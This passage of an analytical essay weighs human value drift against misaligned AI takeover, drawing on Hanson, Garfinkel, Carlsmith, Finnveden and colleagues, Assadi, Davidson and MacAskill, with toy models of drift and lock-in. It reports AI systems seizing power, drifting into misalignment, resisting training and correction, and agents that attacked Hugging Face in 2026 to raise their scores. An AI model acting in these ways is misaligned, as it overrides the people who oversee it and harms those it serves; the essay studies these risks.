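Grace suggested that these changes were superficial, and that people might still have the same few underlying wants, such as to enjoy their lives. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now. He also doubted that anyone could say which values are the underlying ones. A music lover might accept the loss of one song if hip hop survives, the loss of hip hop if music survives, and the loss of music if people still enjoy something difficult, skilful and expressive. Hanson could find no principle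 for deciding where to stop in this series.

Mowshowitz would be mostly fine with a galaxy full of people who held the values of China in 2000 BC, or those of most other past civilisations, though perhaps not all. He reached this view without relying on a principle. He also thought most ancient visitors would approve of the present once they had got over the shock. Someone who had worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, for example, might happily stop on learning that the harvest didn't depend on it.

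Mowshowitz's judgement about ancient China is one man's reaction, but many people would probably share it, and very few would say the same about a galaxy full of paperclips. The first premise is therefore true of gods, marriage and obedience, but not very damaging. After four thousand years of drift, a modern person seems able to look back without concluding that everything of value is missing. Someone from the past might judge the present more harshly. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be after reflection, but this can't be tested.

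### What changed them

Hanson attributes most changes in human values to cultural evolution. Groups try different customs, and customs spread when the groups that practise them last, grow or attract imitators. In his account, hunter-gatherers had one set of values and farming favoured another. Wealth has since let people return partway to hunter-gatherer values. They accept hierarchy and obedience at work, as farmers did, but outside work they turn to art, travel and looser sexual rules, as hunter-gatherers did. He thinks arguments had little to do with these changes, because people mostly go along with the world they find.

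Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, agrees that nobody chose the modern world. But he disagrees with the main thesis of Hanson's post, partly because he doubts that changing values drove history. During the Neolithic transition, when farming replaced foraging, states grew, slavery became common and diseases spread. This happened because technology and the economy changed, not because people became less egalitarian, keener on slavery or more relaxed about disease. To a significant extent, values changed in response. Garfinkel guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC as it did.

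This matters for the prediction about the far future. If values mostly respond to circumstances, they needn't drift without limit, and they may return when the circumstances do. Hanson's own account of rich people becoming more like foragers fits this fairly well, because it seems to describe values that changed under pressure and partly changed back when the pressure eased.

Another participant in the exchange offered vegetarianism as a counterexample. For centuries, far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Technology and geography don't seem to explain the gap, which matters because factory farming may be one of the largest sources of suffering that humans cause. Garfinkel accepted that cultural accidents can be important and lasting. Europe, for example, has been mainly Christian and the Middle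 East mainly Muslim for over a thousand years. He still thought technology mattered more over long enough periods, because the tools available to a society affect which kinds of society survive. If that selection weakened, he said, random drift might become relatively more important.

The vegetarian case is evidence that two societies with similar tools can end up differing a lot in values that matter morally. It is weaker evidence that values keep changing, because the gap has lasted so long.

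Reflection and competition are also harder to separate than Hanson's second premise requires. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that people may have learned to reflect as well as they do because of competition. The European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. If so, a value can spread by force and still be one that people would endorse on reflection. The commenter worried that societies might backslide without such pressure, in which case people in a calm, uncompetitive world might not soon work out what they want.

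### Faster change and cultural drift

Hanson expects values to change faster because the economy does. In Lantz's summary, Hanson says that 20,000 years ago the world economy took a quarter of a million years to double, a few centuries ago it took 1,000 years, and now it takes about 15. He thinks the economy could double every year and "we" would still adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy were. That may well be true, but it doesn't reassure people if the dominant actors are machines.

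The baseline is a world with obedient AI. The economy would speed up there too, so the third premise is probably stronger in that world than in one that had banned AI. Obedient machines might also help people hold on to their values, if that can be done at all. It is hard to say what a world without AI would look like. Aaronson couldn't really imagine a civilisation whose technology kept improving but never produced smarter computers, and Hanson's version of the future without AI also includes genetic engineering and ems, which are copies of particular human brains running on computers.

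In recent years Hanson has become more worried about human culture. On his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he describes cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. The subtitle of Ivan's interview with him, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower and adds "and we broke it". According to The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), he regards today's single world culture as a historical anomaly. Selection needs variety. When there were many separate cultures, one with a ruinous custom could shrink while its neighbours carried on. If such a custom spreads through a single world culture, there are no healthy neighbours to replace it.

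This later theory both supports and weakens Hanson's argument. It makes the human future look worse, which lowers the baseline for comparison with AI and strengthens the case that AI isn't the only danger. But Hanson had told Mowshowitz that people at least know what happens under decentralised, competitive change, and had told Grace that his most confident prediction was that descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. If people have broken that process, its past results are a poor reason to trust it.

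AI systems competing with one another might supply the missing variety and selection. Whether that would solve the problem depends on what competition selects for. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, describes the fear that AI systems that can copy themselves very quickly would compete so hard that they would lose any alignment they began with, leaving only identical systems that seek power and resources. Millidge then asks whether competition really destroys all values. We can't settle that from human history, which only includes competition among humans.

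### How far values can move

In a blog post that a participant quoted to Garfinkel, Hanson wrote that humans can already express a very wide range of values and that he saw no obvious limits. He accepted that AI could in principle have any values, but expected them to stay near human ones in the shorter run because of the roles AI would fill. Garfinkel replied that human biology creates strong biases toward certain values, if not hard limits, and that AI need not share them. He therefore thought AI was a natural focus for someone worried about future agents with very different and bad values.

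It helps to picture this in space. *Values form a shifting landscape and why you might care* treats every possible set of values, including those of a particular person, a church or an alien, as a point, with similar sets close together. Drift is then a walk through the space, and the dispute is about whether anything pulls the walker back. *A model of value drift* uses two quantities that bear on this, the variance of the drift and its autocorrelation, which is how closely values at one time resemble those just before. A much simpler version, with one dimension, is enough to show what Hanson and Garfinkel disagree about. Let x be how far values have moved from where they started. In each generation

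new x = ρ × old x + a random step of typical size 1

If ρ is less than 1, something such as biology pulls values part of the way back to their starting point each time, and if ρ is 1, nothing does. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the starting point.

| Generations | No pull (ρ = 1) | Weak pull (ρ = 0.99) | Stronger pull (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
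| 100 | 10 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.1 | 2.3 |

Roughly a hundred generations separate Aristotle from the present. If values drift like a random walk, taking one step per generation, they would typically end up about 10 steps from where they started over that time, or 6.6 if something weakly pulled them back. Since we have only one history to observe, we couldn't tell from it whether there was a pull. After 10,000 generations, values with no pull would typically have drifted much farther than values with one. The historical record can therefore strongly support Hanson's first premise while providing very little evidence about his fourth, which concerns larger changes in values than any human society has had time to undergo.

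Real values vary along many dimensions, which makes an accidental return less likely. A random walk on a grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually in one or two dimensions, but in three dimensions the chance is only about a third. So values that drifted away would probably not return unless something pulled them back.

Garfinkel's reply amounts to a claim that something pulls human values in a particular direction, and that AI might have no such pull or might be pulled elsewhere. Hanson thinks this asymmetry needs defending. In his conversation with Aaronson, he said that people who expect doom must believe that some core would keep human descendants within bounds whatever their technology and culture, while nothing would do the same for AI. Aaronson had mentioned a novel in which Plato returns to the modern world and quickly accepts that women are his intellectual equals.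 Hanson allowed that Plato might change his mind because he was human, but pointed out that AI would start out on the same path as people, having learned from what they wrote.

It seems plausible that shared bodies limit how far human values drift, since people get hungry, fall in love, raise children and dread pain in every documented culture. The reply is much weaker for descendants who rewrite their genes or live as software, because they could remove that limit themselves. Garfinkel's difference between AI and people is therefore one of kind for now, but would become one of degree if people thoroughly redesigned themselves.

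Hanson fairly objects that people usually compare the strangest AI of the far future with the humans of today, when they should compare near-term AI with near-term humans and distant AI with distant humans. But this could also count against him if AI took permanent control within the next few decades, because the alternative at that moment would be people whose values had hardly changed.

AI drift may differ from human drift in whether anyone is left to experience anything, which has little to do with how far values move. Grace said that a world in which a number in a ledger goes up, with nobody experiencing anything, would lack whatever she cares about. Human drift over the coming centuries seems very unlikely to produce such a world, because biological people feel things whatever they believe. Hanson thought buyers would want conscious machines and that engineers could supply an experience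 "module" cheaply. Grace doubted both, and thought some people might prefer a cook or chauffeur that felt nothing.

### Speed, continuity, consent and violence

Hanson would say that faster drift is just more drift per year, and he is right that the difference is one of degree. Suppose people lose 10% of what remains of their present values each time the economy doubles. If it doubles every 15 years, they keep about half after a century. If it doubles every year, they lose half in under seven years and practically everything within the century. Hanson thinks people's concern for the future should fade with the amount of change rather than the number of years, which would make the two histories equally bad after the same number of doublings. For someone who doesn't discount the future at all, losing everything of value in 50 years is hardly worse than losing it in 10,000, since even 10,000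 years is only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. Speed matters more in practice, because a society that drifts slowly has many generations in which someone might notice and object.

Aaronson cared most about continuity. He thought people would accept a change of 1% per generation even if it added up to a very different world, whereas an abrupt takeover would resemble an alien invasion, or the arrival of *Homo sapiens* among earlier human species that it mostly wiped out. This is also a difference of degree, and it doesn't always separate AI from humans. Conquerors have replaced whole cultures within a lifetime, while the loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* comes through small improvements in AI that gradually weaken voting and consumer choice. Gradual change gives each generation more influence over the next, but it also makes it easier to mistake a loss for a change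 of mind.

The earlier generation's consent doesn't clearly separate human value drift from AI value drift, because nobody asked hunter-gatherers whether they wanted states and slavery. Hanson points out that people today are glad the Greeks didn't force later generations to stay Greek. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings devoted to maximising suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that their values gave way. If someone could convince Aristotle that nobody is by nature another person's property, he would endorse the end of slavery. By this test consent is a matter of degree, and human drift probably does better than drift toward paperclips. Hanson can't easily use the test, because he denies that reason did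 much to change values. He is left holding that the Greeks might be horrified even after reflection, and that people today should still copy their lack of control over later generations' values.

Violence is different in kind from value drift, since values can change completely without anyone dying early. But it doesn't neatly separate AI from humans, because people have murdered for land and ideas throughout history, and AI could change the world's values peacefully. Hanson doesn't expect AI systems to kill more than people would, though he doesn't defend killing. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that AI systems might never unite against humanity, much as clever people don't think of themselves as a side, though divisions among the systems would do people little good unless many of them were aligned. Violence could easily be the most important difference for people now alive, but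 someone adding up value over a billion years would give far more weight to what the survivors, human or machine, wanted afterward.

### More control or less worry

Garfinkel's conclusion is narrower than Hanson's. He thinks people shouldn't describe the danger as humanity losing control of its future, because no generation has really had such control while competition and drift were strong. He suggests three clearer worries:

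- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world.
- Humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things deliberately.

He points out that people in the film *The Matrix* may have at least as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers did 20,000 years ago, but far less control over their own lives. All three worries could come true even if machines do roughly what their users intend. A missed chance to coordinate might resemble the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, which had much more to do with politics than with engineering.

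One reader suggested that misaligned AI could take away humanity's potential for control, even if humanity had never used it. Another supposed that AI will take control regardless, so shaping the transition is the first and last chance anyone will get. That reader thought this stronger claim was less likely but important enough to act on. If it is true, the transition to AI differs in kind from the transition to farming, which made slavery common, but after which people were still around to abolish it thousands of years later.

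Carlsmith and Hanson draw opposite lessons from value drift. If Hanson is right that human descendants, left to themselves, would end up creating a world as worthless to people today as one full of paperclips, Carlsmith thinks someone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more influence over human values as well, but no new reason to relax about AI.

The invented numbers partly support both men. Suppose drift would reduce the value of the human future from 0.5 to 0.05, and misaligned AI, with a 20% chance of taking over, would also leave 0.05. Preventing the takeover alone gains nothing, as Hanson's argument implies. Stopping the drift alone raises the expected value to 0.41, and preventing the takeover as well adds another 0.09. Alignment research would therefore be valuable in this world only to people who had some way of dealing with drift.

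Carlsmith is openly uneasy about shaping the values of people who don't exist yet. He asks what right anyone has to interfere with them, and whether doing so amounts to playing God or Stalin. But he rejects Hanson's charge that it would be brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who loves paperclips, and someone diverts it toward a button that will create Bill, who has decent principles, nobody has tampered with Sally's mind. Such a person also wouldn't have to freeze today's opinions, since they could leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith admits that brainwashing is a much more serious worry when training present-day AI systems, because developers, unlike someone choosing between the buttons, don't create a mind from scratch.

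Hanson's main argument against controlling values is that it would be dangerous and would hold civilisation back. A country that refuses to change falls behind those that change, so controlling values would need some form of world government. People have little experience with world government, and he thinks it has enormous dangers. He also thinks nuclear power could have given people ten times as much energy if they had been less cautious. A civilisation that feared strange descendants might forbid anyone to leave for another star, since it couldn't control the colonists, and it would then stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He would rather fill the nearest million galaxies for a billion years with descendants who would seem very weird to people today.

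Hanson also doubts that control could work. He accepted Mowshowitz's summary of his view, which is that getting AI to behave well enough is easy in the short run but guaranteeing its values is impossible in the long run. He thinks creatures whose values could never change would be poorer and less interesting, and that people don't know enough to make good choices in advance. If engineers in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about what computers should be like before building any, they probably wouldn't have learned much.

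His remaining argument is that favouring one's family makes evolutionary sense because it passes on one's genes and ideas, whereas favouring one's own generation over later ones, or people on Earth over colonists in space, passes on nothing extra. He thinks the same is true of favouring humans over machines, since AI could carry human ideas forward even without human genes. He expects creatures that are loyal to their lineage to outcompete those that are loyal to their present form. That may be a good prediction, but it gives no reason to want those creatures to win, and a person who values kindness more than winning can reasonably stay loyal to kindness.

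The argument about what caution would sacrifice is harder to dismiss. But a thousand years of caution that let people choose better values would take only a millionth of the billion years they might have. Hanson fears that the caution would never end, and a world government strong enough to impose it might well be strong enough to make it permanent. Mowshowitz shared much of that fear but was willing to accept the danger to avoid an AI that destroys everything good. He also remarked that most people who believed what Hanson believes about AI would oppose building it. Hanson agreed and said he was betting against them, because if our ancestors had foreseen how strange the future would become and united to prevent it, none of us would exist. Beings devoted to maximising suffering could say the same about their ancestors, so this argument does not show that a future is worth allowing.

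## Whether values can be made to last

Hanson thinks nobody can guarantee values in the long run, in machines or in people. This matters for the claim about AI because a takeover by misaligned AI destroys most of the long-run future's value only if the world never recovers, and preventing it saves most of that value only if good values would otherwise have lasted. If people would have lost those values after ten thousand years anyway, preventing the takeover saves only ten thousand good years.

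A bad future is easier to sustain than a good one. A good future lasts only if particular values survive, while a bad one can change in any number of ways and stay bad, as long as no change happens to bring back something worth having. If machines built to make paperclips drifted to a different goal after a million years, the new goal would probably be equally pointless. So evidence that values are hard to preserve should lower our confidence that a good future would last more than our confidence that a bad one would.

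Lock-in is a state in which the values that steer the world stay fixed for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in*, the most detailed study of the subject, defines it slightly differently, as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out. By that definition, human extinction is a kind of lock-in. The definition also doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly locks in his own opinions from a society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already reflected for so long.

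### The case that values could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, assume that people have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue for three things:

1. People could store detailed values for a very long time without losing any information.
2. Institutions run by AI could pursue those values faithfully.
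3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it, it could carry on for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These are claims about what would be possible. Finnveden and colleagues say much less about whether anyone would do it.

The historical record looks discouraging for making values last, since Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. One reply is that regimes have fallen to invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders, and that AGI could remove all of these causes. But death may matter less than one would expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

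### Storing values

Writing preserves too little of what people value. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. With AGI, people could store a whole mind that could answer such questions. It might be a copy of a human brain running on a computer, or an AI system that had questioned the people whose values it was meant to preserve at length about how they would settle hard cases.

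Copying errors needn't build up, because the institution can keep many copies and repair damaged ones from the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage each year. With three copies, most would be damaged in the same year about once every 3,400 years. With 21 copies, the chance of this happening at all in a billion years is about one in 30 million.

The copies are independent only if they are far apart, since a meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every copy in it. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid, and it is hard to disagree. But a perfectly preserved rule can still be unclear once the world has changed.

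### Acting on them

The institution also needs AI systems that share its goals, and nobody yet knows how to make them reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level systems and could ban rival ones, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. The founders might also tolerate small errors, since they might prefer a machine that mostly shared their values to a long line of descendants who each inherited them imperfectly.

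If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, but they don't discuss whether it could then lock in its own goals. It could store those goals as well as people could, but it would have to align its successors with itself, and might find that as hard as people do.

Even an AI system that starts out aligned has to keep learning about a changing world, and learning might change what it wants. This is because its values might be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be. The main remedy is to start an untouched copy of the original system for each important decision, tell it what it needs to know, and ask it what to do. Giving several copies the evidence in different orders could show whether the order affects their answers. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting the original system to calling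 up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

But after a million years, a ghost might need a long education before it could understand the question, and that education might change its values. An institution that feared this enough could forbid certain topics, end philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress. If it halted progress too early, it might still be stuck on Earth when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

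Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about this step than about the other two. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) explore one possible source. They hypothesize that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select the modifications for alignment, because their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable. In their example, developers give a system long-term memory so it can spend months learning new research topics, and the memory changes how it tends to behave.

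They don't think the hypothesis always holds, but small risks add up. If each modification has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting fault that the tests miss, there is a 63% chance of at least one such fault after a thousand modifications. Restoring an old copy solves this only while that copy is still good enough for the job.

### Defending the institution

Toby Ord has put the existential risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving such disasters for a million years. An AI-run institution should have much better odds. Disease wouldn't affect it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines running on nuclear power could survive that.

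Loyal machines could also watch everyone who might rebel. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock for a year would cost nearly $88,000. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, so ten years later the cost might be about $300 to $15,000. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution kept others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world. Aliens could also arrive with superior forces, though probably not for billions of years.

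The weakest part of this step is the assumption that the institution is already dominant. MacAskill thinks a government could reach that position gradually. If its leaders can secure their power for ten years, they can use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, a government would need 17 periods to last a million years. With a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 42% chance of surviving all 17, so its leaders would need to become more secure over time.

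### Competition that nobody controls

If no one gains that much control, competition may go on changing the world's values. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread because farmers could outnumber and displace foragers. He leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

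Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The ones that work hardest multiply, and traits that don't help them compete gradually disappear, possibly including consciousness. In space, settlers who use their resources only for further settlement outgrow those who also use them for other things. Obedient AI wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because an owner who tells his machines to expand above all else may soon have far more of them than an owner who tells hers to build concert halls.

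Competition may seem weak today because rich countries can keep customs that don't help them compete. Assadi gives two reasons why this might not last. First, if fixed resources can yield only limited wealth, economic growth must eventually stop, and population growth could then push incomes back to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out institutions that don't suit the current technology, but it would have plenty of time if technology stopped changing.

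He describes three conditions that could let people choose their future:

- **World government.** A single authority could ban practices that are profitable but that nobody wants.
- **Strong coordination.** Separate powers could agree to limit themselves. In the 1970s the licensed fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves.
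- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a group can ignore its competitors and still keep its territory. The Andaman Islanders could go on foraging because for a long time farmers had no way to reach them.

A defensive advantage is attractive because it requires no agreement. Groups could compete hard until they had secured their own star systems and then live however they liked, if the competition hadn't already changed what they wanted. But it would protect whoever holds the territory, including tyrants and machines that make paperclips. MacAskill points out that the initial division of space could then last indefinitely, so letting groups keep whatever they claimed first would favour whoever was strongest at the start. Secure borders also wouldn't stop a group's own values from drifting.

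If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of these conditions, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented probabilities of 60%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 18%, assuming that people neither go extinct nor lose control to AI first. A 20% chance that they do lowers the minimum to about 14%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might fail to control competition, or might break up after a million years, with 99.9% of a billion-year future still to come. To get the minimum below 1%, someone would have to be quite confident that these conditions will arise. Setting each of the three probabilities at 20% only brings it down to 0.8%.

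Assadi disagrees with Finnveden and colleagues less than it first appears. He accepts that AGI might allow a civilisation to keep its values, and he cites their work on how. But he asks whether the dominant institution they assume will ever exist. There has never been a world government, but for most of history nobody had the technology to run one, so its past absence is only weak evidence that there won't be one in the future.

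Assadi also doubts that people can do much to stop this process. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, deciding to stop competition will probably achieve little. Promoting world government also raises the risk of a global tyranny, which could let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. He thinks coordination between separate powers may be more promising, but it requires them to trust each other's machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking software for checking warheads under an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead.

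### If alignment only delays the loss

If people align AI but competition or drift later destroys what they valued, alignment will only have delayed the loss. Barnett (2026) makes a similar objection to delaying AI in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He says that anyone who defends delay by appealing to the far future must show that it would put the world on a lastingly better course, rather than just postpone a transition to AI control that was coming anyway. He considers this an extraordinarily strong claim, and says most people would doubt a similar claim about housing policy.

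In one possible future, misaligned AI takes over in 2100 and nothing afterwards has any value. In another, people align AI and live well for another 10,000 years, but competition then produces an equally worthless world. If ten billion people live in each century, the second future contains a trillion more good lives. That is an enormous benefit by ordinary standards, but a tiny part of what a billion good years would contain.

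| How long good values last after alignment | Good centuries gained | Share of a billion good years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.001% |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 million years | 1 million | 10% |
| 1 billion years | 10 million | 100% |

If good values were certain to end after 10,000 years, misaligned AI could still destroy a large share of the baseline, but it would account for almost none of the whole shortfall. The same is true in Thorstad's model of a world that stays dangerous.

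But the delay is the main benefit of alignment only if we are nearly certain that values will drift. If good values have even a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years after alignment, and otherwise last 10,000 years, alignment gains about 100,000 good centuries on average, a thousand times as many as the delay alone. History can't give us that certainty, because no past society had the tools that Finnveden and colleagues describe. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles.

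MacAskill also notes that people who expect the effects of everything except extinction to fade can't easily make an exception for AI takeover, because it would probably replace one civilisation with another, as Barnett also argues. Someone who thinks it's hopeless to predict whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better distant future needs a reason to be more confident when comparing human and machine dominance. One possible reason is that the difference between humans and machines is much larger, though MacAskill thinks human-directed futures could also differ enormously in value.

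The best reply to the objection is that delay gives people time to make good values last. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Suppose that each century an aligned society has a 1% chance of making good values secure and a 3% chance of losing them for good. It then has a 25% chance (1 ÷ (1 + 3)) of eventually making them secure, and a 98% chance of reaching one of the two outcomes within 10,000 years. Aligned AI could improve the odds of a good outcome by helping people negotiate, check that others are keeping their promises, and work out what they want. After an AI takeover, people would probably have no opportunity to make good values secure.

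### Keeping the mistakes

The same tools could preserve moral mistakes that their users might not recognize. If a machine had been built in 1790 to enforce the American Constitution exactly as its drafters understood it, it would have returned escaped slaves to their owners.

MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations replacing old ones, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. After AGI, most new minds will probably be designed, and their designers could give them the moral opinions of the day. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make his own faith unshakeable, and others might be pressured to prove their loyalty by making themselves permanently unable to consider a view their community hated.

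Finnveden and colleagues suggest making institutions stable against everything except changes that people endorse, such as those that come from voting or moral reflection. But it is hard to tell reflection from drift. One of their tests for drift is whether an earlier, less informed copy of an AI system would firmly reject the later version's conclusions. If Aristotle had founded the institution, this test would probably have flagged its AI systems' first doubts that slavery was natural. Another test, whether a system's conclusions depend on the order in which it heard the arguments, might not flag the same change. The founders would have to decide which tests to trust before they knew which of their own beliefs were wrong.

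Leaders might not feel able to wait before locking in their values. AGI could speed up change so much that they would need a far more stable world just to survive and stay in power for life. Anyone who leaves the question of values open also risks losing to someone who doesn't. Finnveden and colleagues think a group could first make society secure in other ways, then become surer of its values over hundreds of years of reflection. For that to work, leaders who could lock in their own values at any time would have to keep choosing not to.

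## Other ways the future could lose its value

A leader with bad goals could ruin the future using AI systems that obeyed him perfectly. A free society could ruin it by being wrong about what matters, and states could ruin it by fighting each other with AI systems that stayed loyal to them. If causes like these would together destroy more value than misaligned AI, then misaligned AI would account for less than half of the total loss.

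Christiano told Filan in 2021 that the 10% or 20% loss he expected from misalignment was a minority of humanity's total shortfall. In a 2019 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, he said that people were most likely to fail by surviving and heading in the wrong direction, which he thought "much, much more likely than going extinct". AI systems with unwanted goals could also send a surviving humanity in the wrong direction, and Christiano didn't say how much of the danger came from them, so the 2019 remark doesn't rank AI below other causes.

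### A ruler with obedient machines

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and either group can refuse. According to the report *AI-enabled coups*, AI could remove this check and let a small group seize power once it surpasses the best human experts in areas like weapons development, strategy and hacking. The people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and they could succeed even in an established democracy.

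MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflecting on them. He said that people who gain total power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, have usually been selected partly for bad traits. He also thought such rulers would be less likely to reflect well, because people tend to improve their values by dealing with others. Wiblin added that this works best between equals who push back.

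In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares such a ruler with an AI that seizes power for itself, and leans toward thinking the AI would be less bad. His note is rough but sets out the considerations on both sides unusually fully. He starts by comparing the average person with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI for appearing kind and honest, and can watch it far more closely than a society can watch its members. In one of several experiments a reader collected on this, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, while people cooperated about 37% of the time. The reader pointed out, though, that the model had nothing to win or lose.

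Davidson accepts that averages are a poor guide, because the average person and the average AI don't seize power. An AI that did would have resisted its training, and so little is known about what future AI systems will value that the worst of them could be very bad. He thinks a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to teach the AI to accept correction and respect the law, though they might still have taught it fairly good aims. The people who would seize power are also worse than average, and more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful. But a ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

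Much depends on whether an AI's aims would make sense to people. Davidson thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AI both learn, so an AI would probably pursue things that people understand and mostly approve of. One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* replied that neural networks trained by reward often learn goals their trainers never intended, and that these goals may become harder to recognise as the systems grow more complex. Another commenter thought Davidson would be right if training stayed much the same, but wrong if developers relied much more on rewarding AIs for results.

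Davidson himself worried that automated scoring would teach AI systems to avoid anything that wasn't strictly necessary for the task, although he still expected them to create a good deal of value. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 to get better scores are evidence for this worry. Their aim was also easy to understand, which shows that an aim can make sense to people and still be worth almost nothing on the scale of galaxies.

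The readers also disagreed about extinction. One argued that AI would be much more likely to cause it than humans would, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. Another replied that past tyrants needed other people, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first reader thought most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people, even if a tyrant only wants them to cower. The second expected machines to make better company. If the first reader is right, a tyrant would at least leave some people alive, and they might one day win back control, though loyal machines that never age would make this harder than in the past.

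Human takeover can also be hard to tell apart from AI takeover, because a human ruler of the world would see, decide and act largely through AI. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* sensibly uses "takeover" only for AI systems that egregiously go against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. Under this definition, a human coup could become an AI takeover partway through if the AI systems carried it out as ordered and then kept the power.

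Preventing one kind of takeover may make the other more likely. Some people who worry about extinction want very few groups to control advanced AI, because each additional group could build a misaligned superintelligence or a bioweapon. MacAskill doesn't think this view is insane, but he wants power spread more widely. He has explored how several countries, most of them democracies, could build superintelligence together. Any one democracy might turn authoritarian during the transition, but five would be unlikely to do so together, and each would want the shared AI to refuse to help with a coup in the others. He told Wiblin that concentration of power was still his main worry about such a project.

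### Moral error in a free and prosperous world

Most of the future's value could be lost even if no one seizes power. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a world of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to live almost however they like. War has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. They call this a common-sense utopia and argue that it could still fall far short of the best future people could achieve.

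They say a future falls "far short" if a near-best future is more than twice as good. This means that a 50% chance of the near-best future and a 50% chance of extinction would be better than getting the other future for certain. The common-sense utopia could fall far short because people in it had made a mistake that they didn't notice or didn't mind. Many of the possible mistakes have opposites that would be just as bad according to a different moral view.

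| Question | A possible mistake | The opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How should society treat digital minds? | People own them like software, although they have moral claims | They get full voting rights, soon outnumber people, and human values lose their influence |
| What makes a life go well? | Minds feel constant bliss but have no friends or knowledge | People lead rich, varied lives with resources that could have supported far more bliss |
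| How many lives should there be? | A small, very happy population misses the chance to create many more good lives | Huge numbers of lives are happy but too short to be worth adding |
| What should happen in space? | Settlers use up a wilderness they should have preserved | People preserve barren rock that could have supported flourishing lives |

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* concludes that for most such questions, no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. If the future's value is the product of how well people do on each question, as in the earlier discussion of fragile values, one bad answer could lose most of that value.

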